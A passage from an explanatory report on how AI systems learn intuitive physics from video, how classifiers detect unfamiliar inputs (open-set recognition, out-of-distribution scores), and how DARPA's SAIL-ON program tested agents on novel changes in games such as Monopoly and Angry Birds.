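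V-JEPA's 98 percent was therefore a large improvement. Garrido and colleagues also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal LLMs (language models that can also take in images or video), but all three did little better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, still scored above 70 percent on every IntPhys principle. The researchers concluded that a machine can learn intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. However, V-JEPA scored only 66 and 62 percent on two other benchmarks and was close to chance on solidity and collisions, which depend on how objects affect each other.

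Several of the same researchers then made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), with near-photographic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in the way. The ball should hit the brick and change course if there is one, but a sudden change of course is impossible if there isn't.

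| Model | What it does | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Predicts features | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predicts features | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | Generates future frames | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers questions about a video | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | Answers questions about a video | not reported | 53.8% |

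People scored 96.4 percent on IntPhys 2, but as on the abductive test, that figure comes from majority votes among three people, so a typical person would probably score lower. Each model's score in the table is the best from several runs with different settings, which favors the models. The language models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

IntPhys 2 does not seem to be harder for people. On the original IntPhys, among clips with a screen, individuals missed or misjudged 30 percent of those testing permanence and 47 percent of those testing continuity. The two studies used different procedures, but the contrast suggests that the new scenes are hard for reasons specific to the models. Bordes and colleagues suggest memory as a reason. The models process only short stretches of video, so some may have lost track of an object that was out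 of sight for several seconds. If so, they could have the right expectations about hidden objects and still fail the test.

Small differences between scores on IntPhys 2 probably mean little, because a network can evidently score about 60 percent without any understanding of physics. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) tested four networks trained only on still images. They measured how smoothly each network's features changed from frame to frame and chose the jerkier clip as the impossible one. The networks scored 59 to 62 percent, slightly more than V-JEPA 2. The researchers do not claim that the networks represent physics, and their measure ignores the direction of time, so it cannot distinguish a clip of a falling glass from the same clip played backward.

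### Video generators

Internò and colleagues list the scores of 12 video generators on LikePhys, a benchmark that checks whether a generator rates a possible clip as more likely than a matched impossible one. All 12 scored between 39 and 56 percent.

Newer video generators make clips that look far more realistic, but objects still vanish or pass through each other. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems by giving them the first half of an animation and a description of the scene, then having them generate the second half. In one task, three balls roll into a tunnel and should come out in the same lanes. Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced a fourth ball, partly because it is designed to edit the frames it receives and is poorly suited to showing what happens next. In another task, a ball is under one of three cups on a turntable,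 which makes half a turn. Seedance 2.5 turned the cups correctly but then lifted the wrong one.

The study does not give a pass rate. Its ranking comes from 361 judgments by twenty people who compared pairs of generated clips, so the top systems, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, may still make many mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also trained their own model on 1.5 million clips of such scenes, and it came third overall. It ranked first at keeping a hidden scene unchanged but eighth at collisions. Its training clips came from the same 150 programs as the test, so the result shows that practice on these tasks helps but is weaker evidence of general common sense. The MCS evaluators had restricted training material to avoid this problem.

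Surprise scores are often wrong about single clips, but they can apparently still help generators by picking out the better clips from a group. *SPAR* (2026) describes Physics-IQ as a test of how well a system continues videos of real physical events. Internò and colleagues had the generator MAGI-1 make 16 continuations of each video and used different methods to choose one. MAGI-1 scored 50.0 without this selection, 62.3 when the choice was based on V-JEPA 2's prediction error, and 64.5 when it was based on the smoothness of the still-image networks' features.

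### Built-in structure or more video?

Researchers who favor built-in structure think a model needs some notion of an object before it can learn how objects behave. Xu and Cai explain that ADEPT, for example, combines rough descriptions of objects with probabilistic reasoning about physics. This view predicts that general-purpose models will learn surface patterns and fail when the scenery changes. V-JEPA's drop from 98 to 54 percent fits the prediction, as does V-JEPA 2's trouble with the falling ball. V-JEPA's success on IntPhys counts against the strongest version of the view, that a model cannot acquire any expectations about how objects behave from video.

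The failure of one approach does not show that models with built-in objects would succeed, because Bordes and colleagues did not test such a model on IntPhys 2. It would have to find the objects in a cluttered scene while the camera moves, whereas the MIT models that did so well on the infant benchmarks were given most of that information.

Garrido and colleagues think that general learning is enough if the model predicts features and not pixels. If so, feature models should beat pixel models, and more training should help. V-JEPA, a feature model, did beat VideoMAEv2, a pixel model, on IntPhys. But Cosmos, whose features are designed for reproducing images, later scored 85 percent on IntPhys, and V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 had the same score on IntPhys 2. The benefit of more video is also unclear. V-JEPA 2 had about ten times as many training samples as V-JEPA, yet it scored 11 points lower on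 IntPhys and only 4 points higher on IntPhys 2. Supporters of this approach could reply that IntPhys 2 mostly tests memory, which engineers know how to extend.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (December 2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues asked whether the kind of video matters more than the amount. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50 percent on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52 percent in their tests. They concluded that changing the amount and type of video may not be enough, and suggested adding data about the child's own movements.

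Using video from a child's viewpoint did not readily solve the problem, but the experiment doesn't show that video is insufficient. When every model scores near chance, we can't tell from the test which training data is better. The 472 hours of video are also less than half of what a four-month-old has seen. Su and colleagues did not train a model on movement data, so their suggestion is still a hypothesis.

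If action is necessary, models that can act should do better than models that only watch, especially on collisions and solidity. V-JEPA's weakness on those principles fits this prediction, but Garrido and colleagues give other possible reasons for it, including that such events are rare in its training videos. Infants keep track of hidden objects by about three and a half months, when most can barely reach for things, so action seems unlikely to be necessary for object permanence. It may still matter for learning what happens when objects collide. None of these experiments gave a model a sense of touch, so they provide no direct evidence on whether touch would help.

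### Using the knowledge

Riochet and colleagues warned from the start that their test does not measure how well a system can use what it knows. The two-year-olds who reach for a falling object in the wrong place show that a child can know something without being able to use it. Most benchmarks have the same limit. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 16, of which only five let the system act.

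One of the five, PHYRE, consists of two-dimensional puzzles. The system chooses the size and position of a ball, the simulation runs, and the puzzle is solved if two other objects end up touching. PHYRE's main score is out of 100 and is higher for systems that need fewer attempts. By 2023, the best result was 86 on new versions of familiar puzzles but 56 on unfamiliar types, so a lot of the skill did not transfer.

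In Virtual Tools, another of these benchmarks, the player places a tool so that a red ball reaches a goal. Melnik and colleagues report that a program did about as well as people. It tried random placements in a simulator, acted on the most promising and learned from the results. This supports the case for built-in structure, but the program used a noisy copy of the game's own physics, so it did not have to learn physics itself.

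For robots, the closest evidence comes from models that predict what the camera will see after a given action. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents one such model and tests it in three simulated environments. Its prediction error rose when the researchers suddenly moved an object to a random place. Hristov and colleagues tested this model and two similar ones by giving them the wrong action while keeping the outcome the same. All three had larger errors, so they were using information about the action. But changing the colors in the scene also raised their errors, although nothing physical had changed. A robot that relied on prediction error to detect problems might therefore stop because the light had changed.

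## How can a classifier tell that it has met something unfamiliar?

Ordinary image classifiers more often miss something unfamiliar than raise a false alarm. They confidently give it a familiar label because they are designed without an option for "none of the above." Researchers developed several methods to add that option, and agents that handle novelty, including SAIL-ON's, built on them. In laboratory tests, the methods catch many unfamiliar objects, but they do much worse when a new object resembles a known one. When new objects are rare, most of the objects they flag are familiar ones.

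### Why a classifier always picks a known class

A neural network classifier computes one number for each class it knows, here called a class score. A function called softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities:

probability of a class = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all known classes

Suppose a classifier whose only classes are cat, dog and truck gives a photo the scores 5, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of "cat" is 148.4 / 152.1, or 97.6 percent. The three probabilities always add up to 100 percent, even if the photo shows an airplane.

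A classifier's confidence can rise as inputs get stranger, instead of falling towards a third for each of the three classes. Far from the training data, the class scores of many networks change along straight lines, so an input about twice as far out may get scores about twice as large. If the scores reach 10, 2 and 0, with "cat" the highest, the probability of "cat" is 99.96 percent. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that this rise in confidence happens almost always in networks built from ReLUs, a very common component. They reduced the confidence by training image classifiers to be unsure far from the data, but most classifiers do not get such training.

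### Open-set recognition

In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition, in which a system must also reject inputs that belong to no class it was trained on. A standard classifier of the time, the support vector machine, separated dogs from other animals with a flat boundary. It then called everything on the dogs' side a dog, however far it was from any dog in the training data. Scheirer and colleagues called the danger of doing this open space risk, and suggested one way to measure it:

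R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here *x* is a point in the space of image features, and *f*(*x*) is 1 where the classifier labels the point "dog" and 0 elsewhere. *O* is the open space, the region far from known examples, and *S* is a large ball that includes both the training dogs and the open space that the classifier labels "dog." The risk is the fraction of the region labeled "dog" that lies far from any known dog. If that region covers 100 units and 80 of them are far from any known dog, the risk is 0.8.

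A classifier that accepted only near copies of its training photos would eliminate this risk but miss most new dogs. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimized a weighted sum of open space risk and errors on the training data. Their method added a second plane, so "dog" covered the space between the two planes instead of everything on one side of a single plane.

They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

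openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Openness is 1 − √(20 / 46), or 34 percent, for a classifier that has learned ten digits, must recognize those ten, and may also meet 26 letters. If it can meet only digits, openness is zero. The formula depends on the number of classes but not on how similar they are, although a zero is much harder to tell from the letter O than from a W.

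### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, adapted the idea to deep networks by replacing softmax with OpenMax, which uses the pattern of scores across all classes. A photo of a hammerhead shark usually also gets fairly high scores for other sharks and for whales, and low ones for birds and baseballs. An artificial image designed to fool the network may get a high hammerhead score without the rest of this pattern.

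OpenMax works in five steps:

1. For each class, take the training images that the network classified correctly and average their class scores. This gives the class's typical pattern.
2. Measure how far each of those images is from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (20 in the main experiments). Statisticians use this distribution for extreme values. Here it gives the probability that a distance is too large for a member of the class.
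3. For a new image, measure the distance to the average of each of the ten top-scoring classes, and look up the probability that the image is an outlier.
4. Lower each of those scores according to that probability, with more weight on the highest-ranked classes, and add the amount removed to the score of a new class, "unknown."
5. Apply softmax to all the scores. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold.

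The photo with scores of 5, 1 and 0 might have an 80 percent chance of being an outlier among cats. If OpenMax changes only the top score and applies the full 80 percent, it moves 4 of the 5 points to "unknown." The scores are then 1, 1 and 0 for the known classes and 4 for "unknown." Softmax now gives "unknown" 89 percent and "cat" about 4 percent.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 photos from 1,000 known categories, 15,000 photos from 360 other categories, and 15,000 artificial fooling images. OpenMax handled 9,847 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the original network did. The simpler method of rejecting images with a low softmax probability achieved much of that gain, handling 3,450 fewer images correctly than OpenMax.

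OpenMax was good at rejecting fooling images but often failed when an unknown class was closely related to a known one. An unfamiliar species of shark, for example, produces much the same pattern as a familiar one. Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only as measured in the space of class scores, so the proof does not guarantee that OpenMax will reject a new object if the network maps it to the same place as a familiar one. *Learning and the Unknown*, which Boult wrote with other researchers, surveys later open-set methods and concludes that they are still insufficient, especially for deep networks.

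### Out-of-distribution scores

Other researchers approached the problem as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs that come from a different source than the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). An OOD detector gives each input a single number, treated here as a familiarity score, and flags inputs that score below a threshold.

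Hendrycks and Gimpel used the simplest score available, the highest softmax probability. A network trained on handwritten digits classified random noise with an average confidence of 91 percent, but its confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so a high enough threshold could separate most of the digits from most of the noise.

Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. If three familiar images score 9, 7 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones score 6 and 2, the familiar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

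| Network trained on | Unfamiliar input | Average confidence on it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles | Photos of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Blog posts | 93% | 61% |

Softmax probability depends only on the differences between class scores. Scores of 1, −3 and −4 give the same 97.6 percent as 5, 1 and 0, although the network has responded much more weakly. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a measure that keeps this information, the energy score. Its negative is a familiarity score:

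familiarity = log(sum of e^(score) over all known classes)

The energy-based familiarity score is 5.0 for class scores of 5, 1 and 0, but only 1.0 for class scores of 1, −3 and −4. In an example from the paper, a network trained on animals and vehicles was 99 percent confident about a picture of a house number and about 100 percent confident about a familiar image. The two images' familiarity scores were 7.11 and 11.19, which are much easier to tell apart.

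When the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the network also accepted 51 percent of unfamiliar ones using softmax probability and 33 percent using energy. AUROC rose only from 90.9 to 91.9 percent, so the benefit of energy depends on the threshold an operator needs. Energy also doesn't help when scores grow too large. The strange input with scores of 10, 2 and 0 gets a familiarity of 10.0, twice that of the ordinary photo.

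A third kind of score uses distance in feature space. The detector takes a new image's features from one of the network's last layers and measures how far they are from the average of the nearest class. A common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, takes the normal spread of the data into account. If cats' features typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 unit in another, a deviation of 5 units is unremarkable in the first direction but extreme in the second. Measuring distance from a class average is close to the idea behind OpenMax.

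Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a seemingly natural way to detect unfamiliar images can fail badly. The method is to train a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training images, and flag any image to which it assigns a low likelihood. They trained a model on photos of animals and vehicles, then tested it on new photos of the same kind and on pictures of house numbers, which were not in its training data. The model needed an average of 3.46 bits per dimension to encode the new photos but only 2.39 to encode the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the model rated the house numbers as more likely than the kind of images it was trained on. The same failure occurred in three types of generative model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood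 to the animals and vehicles.

An image can have a high likelihood under a model without being typical of what the model learned. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. Anyone who saw that sequence would still suspect a different coin, because typical sequences have about 60 heads.

### Rare novelties and false alarms

AUROC does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how well one will work in use. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of novelties and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of familiar inputs, and one input in every 1,000 is novel. In a million inputs, it catches 950 of the 1,000 novelties and raises 49,950 false alarms on the other 999,000 inputs. Only about 1.9 percent of its 50,900 alarms are real.

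The Patriot batteries in Iraq had a similar problem because they had to pick out a handful of missiles among tens of thousands of friendly flights. An operator who finds that 98 of every 100 alarms are false will probably stop checking them. For about half of the alarms to be real, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent without the detector missing more novelties.

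A change is easier to detect if it lasts. When the rules of a game change, for example, they usually stay changed, so an agent can wait for several alarms in a row before concluding that something is new. This helps less when errors are related, as they usually are, because a patch of fog that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two. If errors were independent, the agent would raise three false alarms in a row only about once in 8,000 tries, and would still catch 86 percent of lasting changes in the first three inputs.

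### No detector works everywhere

A detector learns only from familiar data, so for any fixed rule it is easy to imagine a novelty that the rule would mistake for something familiar. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proved that OOD detection is impossible to learn in some settings, but also found that some of the conditions behind these proofs may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turned several of the negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learnable. Its definition allows the amount of training data a detector needs to depend on the case, whereas a stricter standard requires one amount that is always enough.

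Experiments also give no reason to expect a universal method. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image network that differed only in training, and found that the best detector varied with the training method. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76 percent, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly.

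*MOOD* (2026) reports much worse results for models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, the median AUROC of every ordinary detector was within one point of chance. Even classifiers trained on examples of the unfamiliar data averaged only 54 percent, so in most settings the models' features seem to have contained too little information about novelty for a better scoring method to help much.

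Someone who knows which changes to expect can choose a detector suited to those changes. This is reasonable for a factory that inspects one kind of part, but less so for an army, because its enemy can choose changes it doesn't expect.

### The wrong question?

The most radical criticism comes from Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A detector based on softmax or energy measures how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose. A detector based on distance measures how unusual the input's features are. Neither determines whether the input comes from a different source, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the formulas can fix this.

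In one experiment, researchers trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that separate them, and detection by Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54 percent. The researchers also found the opposite error. Familiar photos containing several objects produced uncertain classifications, and the detectors had trouble distinguishing these photos from unfamiliar ones.

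One obvious remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other." It recognized bottles and cans as "other" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. A related method, which trains a classifier to assign low confidence to a broad collection of outside images, improved detection on most of their tests. But it also lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on distorted versions of familiar images, which the classifier should have classified as usual.

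One reply is that an indirect measure can still be useful. Doctors use thermometers to help detect infection because many infections cause fever, and softmax probability separates animals and vehicles from scenes quite well. But the comparison is imperfect, because doctors know many of the infections that cause no fever, whereas nobody has a list of the novelties that leave a classifier confident.

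Another reply is that some of the failures come from badly built tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a preprint by an independent researcher (Balachandran, 2026), describes a detector with an AUROC of 33 percent, well below chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar documents even though they were in the network's training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data, AUROC rose to 91 percent.

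But once the tests were clean, Balachandran found much the same gap as Li and colleagues. In 19 settings, a classifier given labeled examples of the unfamiliar data separated it from the familiar data with an AUROC of 87 to 100 percent, and no detector without such examples did as well. The network contained the information needed to separate the two, but the detectors had no way to locate it.

Faulty tests can also make detectors look better than they are. Some methods use samples of unfamiliar data to tune their settings. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that a detector tuned on one half of an unfamiliar dataset and tested on the other half may have learned only to recognize that dataset. Its performance drops on a dataset it has never seen, and the drop is larger for methods with more freedom to fit the samples. Li and colleagues therefore seem right about what detectors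 can guarantee, but their criticism doesn't make detectors useless. A detector is worth using where someone has tested it on the kinds of novelty that matter, though a good result on one kind is weak evidence about another.

### Larger models

The example of the dogs is less convincing for large pretrained models, because a network trained on a huge and varied collection of images has features for dogs, airplanes and much else, even if its current task involves only cats and trucks. Li and colleagues accept that larger models and more data reliably improve scores on the standard tests.

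Researchers estimated the best result any detector could get from each model's features by training a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. On a hard test where the unfamiliar classes resembled the known ones, this estimate was more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC for the largest model, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data. The best practical detector did worse still. Newer models may have narrowed both gaps, but the results give no reason to think size alone will close them.

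Pretraining also changes what "unfamiliar" means. Training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes pictures of almost every common object, so a detector that flags only what was missing from that data would rarely flag anything. For a system that sorts cats from trucks, a more useful detector would flag images that don't belong to the task, and the operator has to define which images do.

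### What these methods leave out

In 2019 DARPA complained that open-set methods can spot new classes but not changes of environment, task or goal. The complaint still applies to most later detectors. They are better than earlier methods at finding new kinds of objects, but most judge one input at a time, and many changes cannot be seen in a single input.

In Senator's chess example, rooks start to move like bishops. A photo of the board would still look normal, because every piece and nearly every position is familiar. To flag the first diagonal rook move, a detector would have to score moves instead of positions. A change of goal is even harder to detect. If the aim becomes to capture all the opponent's pawns, the board, the pieces and the legal moves can all stay the same, so a program may have nothing unusual to detect until the result is reported as a loss when it had predicted a win.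 How to respond to an alarm is a separate problem, which Bendale and Boult left to the designer of each system.

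## How did SAIL-ON define and test novelty, and how did its agents do?

SAIL-ON tested agents on changes that no single image can reveal. The agents played long series of games in which something changed partway through and stayed changed. They had to report the change and keep winning. In early results from Monopoly, the best agent kept winning after most changes to prices and layouts, often without correctly reporting that anything had changed. It did much worse with one group of harder changes, which introduced new kinds of property or action. DARPA does not seem to have published full scores from the program's last phase or from the military trial meant to conclude it.

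### Eight kinds of change

DARPA defined novelty as a situation that violates an assumption about agents, the environment or their interactions. Because that definition covers almost anything, a working group of the program's researchers sorted novelties into eight levels, which *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of each level in a research version of Angry Birds, a game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs.

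| Level | What changes | Example in Angry Birds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things that have no goals | A pig or block has a new color |
| 2. Agents | Things that pursue goals | A new fan blows objects to the right |
| 3. Actions | What other agents do | An updraft that was already in the game pushes harder |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships, such as position | The slingshot is on the right instead of the left |
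| 5. Interactions | How things affect each other | Round wooden blocks repel each other and attract everything else |
| 6. Rules | Constraints on everything | Gravity pulls upward |
| 7. Goals | What other agents are trying to do | The updraft now pushes objects down |
| 8. Events | Series of changes that no agent causes | A storm starts after the first bird dies |

The program began with level 1, objects, then added levels 2 to 5 in its second phase and levels 6 to 8 in its third. Researchers also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard, because a higher level is not necessarily harder. Some novelties fit more than one level. In a military scenario from *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), an extra missile site is a change of agents, but an enemy jet that appears mid-mission is an event.

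SAIL-ON's tests left out changes to the agent's own goal. Senator's chess example included a change in the aim of the game, and DARPA had suggested counting the moves a system makes after its objective changes. The "goals" level, however, covers only the goals of other agents. Chadwick and colleagues write that changing the agent's own goal would defeat the purpose of the experiment. That is reasonable, since an agent can hardly be faulted for pursuing the goal its operators gave it. But the results therefore give no evidence about how agents handle such a change, which is the hardest kind to see on the board.

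### Novel to whom?

Chadwick and colleagues point out that if an agent's model of the world limits missiles to a range of 50 kilometers, a missile that flies 51 is technically a novelty for that agent, though such small variations are normal in the real world. An agent that had never assumed a maximum range would encounter no novelty. Because testers control what changes in a game but not what each agent assumes, the same change can be a harder test for one agent than for another.

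Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, tried to make such cases precise. They separate the state of the world, the agent's observations of it, and the agent's internal state. For the world and for the observations, a researcher chooses a measure of dissimilarity and a threshold. A state is novel if it differs by more than the threshold from everything in the record of past states. This record exists outside the agent, so a state does not become novel when the agent forgets it. The agent's internal state provides its own judgment of novelty, which can miss something novel or flag something that isn't.

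They illustrate this with CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole on top of it from falling. The world includes gravity, the weights of the cart and pole, the pole's length and the strength of a push. The agent sees only four numbers, the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole. To compare an old world with a new one, Boult and colleagues start both from the same observation, apply the same push, and measure how far apart the results are:

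dissimilarity = average of (observation expected in the old world − observation in the new world)²

If an agent expects the pole to lean by 1 degree but it leans by 1.5 degrees, that step counts as 0.25 in the average. When the researchers changed the strength of the push or added a steady sideways force, dissimilarity grew with the size of the change.

Regret is a separate measure of how much worse the agent's action turned out than the best possible action. In CartPole, an agent loses a point when the pole or cart goes out of bounds, and its regret is its own loss minus that of an ideal agent. Boult and colleagues were surprised to find that a good agent had zero regret after reasonable changes to gravity or the pole's length, even though it kept calculating with the old values and its predictions were off. Chadwick and colleagues call this kind of change a nuisance novelty, which an agent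 can correctly report even though its operator may not want the report.

The framework helps researchers state what they disagree about, but it does not specify which measure or threshold to use. Boult and colleagues accept that any task has infinitely many possible theories of novelty. A later paper, *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025), simplifies the framework by merging the three spaces into one. DARPA had also wanted numerical measures of how hard a novelty is for an AI system. In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) propose measuring a test world's complexity by its dimensionality, sparsity and diversity. They write that such measures "could" be used to predict difficulty, so the program had apparently not yet reached that goal.

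Boult and colleagues also argue that any method of generating novelties must be incomplete, because a defined set of worlds and ways to transform them is itself a closed world. SAIL-ON's tests relied on such methods, so its scores show only how agents handled novelties that other researchers had thought of. This is a much better test than using novelties invented by an agent's own designers, but it does not fully represent the open world that the program was named for.

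### One trial from start to finish

DARPA assigned one generator team to each domain (a game or other test setting) and had every agent team compete in several domains. The generator teams released a few sample novelties and kept the rest secret. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, in *OpenMIND*, count this single-blind testing among the program's innovations. It still relied partly on trust. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), which describes the Monopoly generator, agents were expected not to exploit syntactic cues, presumably traces that a change leaves in the game's code or data.

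A Monopoly trial went as follows:

1. The agent starts with no memory of earlier trials.
2. It plays 100 games against three simple computer players.
3. In one of the games, the generator changes something without telling the agent, such as the rent on a hotel or the number of properties in a color set. The change stays until the end of the trial.
4. The agent sends a signal once it is confident that something has changed.
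5. It plays the remaining games as well as it can.

Some trials contained no novelty, so that testers could also see how often agents raised an alarm for nothing. The main measures were:

- Correctly detected trials (CDT): the share of trials in which the agent reported a novelty after it arrived and never before.
- False positives: reports of a novelty when nothing has changed.
- Instances needed to detect: the average number of games from the change to the report, counting only correctly detected trials.
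- Novelty reaction performance: the agent's win rate after the change, divided by a standard agent's win rate before it.

Suppose the change occurs in game 31 of each of ten trials. In six trials the agent reports it in game 33, in two it raises a false alarm in game 12, and in two it reports nothing. Its CDT is 60 percent, and it needs three games to detect a change.

Novelty reaction performance reflects both adaptation and ordinary skill. If a strong agent falls from winning 76 percent of its games to 60 percent, and the standard agent won 50 percent before the change, the strong agent scores 1.2 (60 divided by 50) despite its decline. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* instead describes the measure as the percentage change in the agent's own win rate, here a drop of 21 percent. That version better isolates the effect of the change, but it can make an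 agent that played badly to begin with look good.

Besides Monopoly, the domains included Science Birds (the research version of Angry Birds), a harder version of CartPole, and Polycraft, a modified Minecraft in which an agent collects materials to build a pogo stick. DARPA had also suggested object recognition and activity labeling as domains. In those tasks the system's only action is to report a label, so they are closest to open-set recognition.

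Changes also differ in how they affect the task. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which presents a test environment from the Georgia Institute of Technology, illustrates this with a locked door. If the door now needs two keys, the change is a barrier. If it needs a different key, the route is as long as before. If it needs no key, the change is a shortcut, but an agent that never tries the door without a key may go on fetching one forever. A shortcut causes no failure to alert the agent, so the agent needs some curiosity to detect it.

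### OpenMIND

OpenMIND, which David Musliner's team at Smart Information Flow Technologies built, is a planning agent. It has a model that lists the actions it can take, with each action's requirements, effects and cost, and it searches for a sequence that achieves its goal. When something unexpected happens, it tries to repair the model:

1. A plan fails, the planner cannot find a plan, or an unknown item appears.
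2. OpenMIND forms hypotheses about the novelty. One might be that the unknown item is a useful tool for some action.
3. It derives claims that it can test, such as that breaking a tree will cost less with the item.
4. It tries the action, and changes its planning model if the claim holds.

In one Polycraft trial, the novelty was an axe that reduced the effort of breaking trees into logs. Making an axe took more effort than it could save in one game, so OpenMIND's best policy was to use an axe if it had one and ignore any recipe for making one. An agent that pursued every new object would have done worse than one that ignored them all.

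When OpenMIND has no useful hypothesis, it uses cruder tactics. If an object seems to be in the way, it removes the object and checks whether its old plan works again. If it sees nothing new and no pigs to shoot, but the game is not over, it shoots at anything. Musliner and colleagues found that such tactics, which require almost no knowledge of the novelty, were feasible and effective. They also noticed that a little random behavior would have helped the agent past some obstacles in Science Birds without any novelty detection.

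These findings are encouraging for building agents that keep working, but they weaken the tests as evidence of understanding. DARPA wanted agents to identify and characterize novelties as well as respond to them. An agent that wins by shooting at anything has only responded, and the same behavior would be dangerous in an armed aircraft. Musliner and colleagues raise a related problem in their list of lessons, "Simulation Bug or Novelty?" A fault in the game looks the same to an agent as a deliberate change.

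### A Monopoly player that recalculates

The most detailed published scores are for a Monopoly agent from Arizona State University and Tufts University, described in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021). The agent looks only one move ahead because the team thought dice, cards and three opponents created too many possible futures for a deeper search to be practical. They also thought a large neural network trained on normal Monopoly might fail once the rules changed.

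For each possible move, the agent estimates the value of the position that would follow:

value = property owned + short-term rent + long-term rent + value of completing a color set

Both rent terms equal the rent the agent expects to collect minus the rent it expects to pay. The short-term one covers the next five turns and uses the probability of each player landing on each square. The long-term one covers five trips around the board and treats all squares as equally likely. For the last term, the agent works out how much rent it could collect from each color set if it bought and developed the whole set, then halves that figure for every property it still lacks. A set that could bring in $800 counts as $200 if two properties are missing. The agent uses the highest of these figures. It also rejects any move that would leave it too close to bankruptcy.

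The agent adapts mostly because rents, prices and dice are inputs to this formula. When the game reports a new rent, the agent uses it in the next calculation. It infers other changes from experience. For example, if one die keeps landing on six, the agent raises its estimate of the probability of a six and recalculates where the players are likely to land. It detects novelties by comparing such values with the ones it expected.

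An independent team tested the agent against others in the program. The novelties were new classes, such as new types of property or action; new attributes, such as a different mortgage rate; and new representations, such as properties in different positions on the board. "Detected" here means the same as CDT.

| Novelty | Detected | Detected, best rival | Games won | Games won, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
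| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
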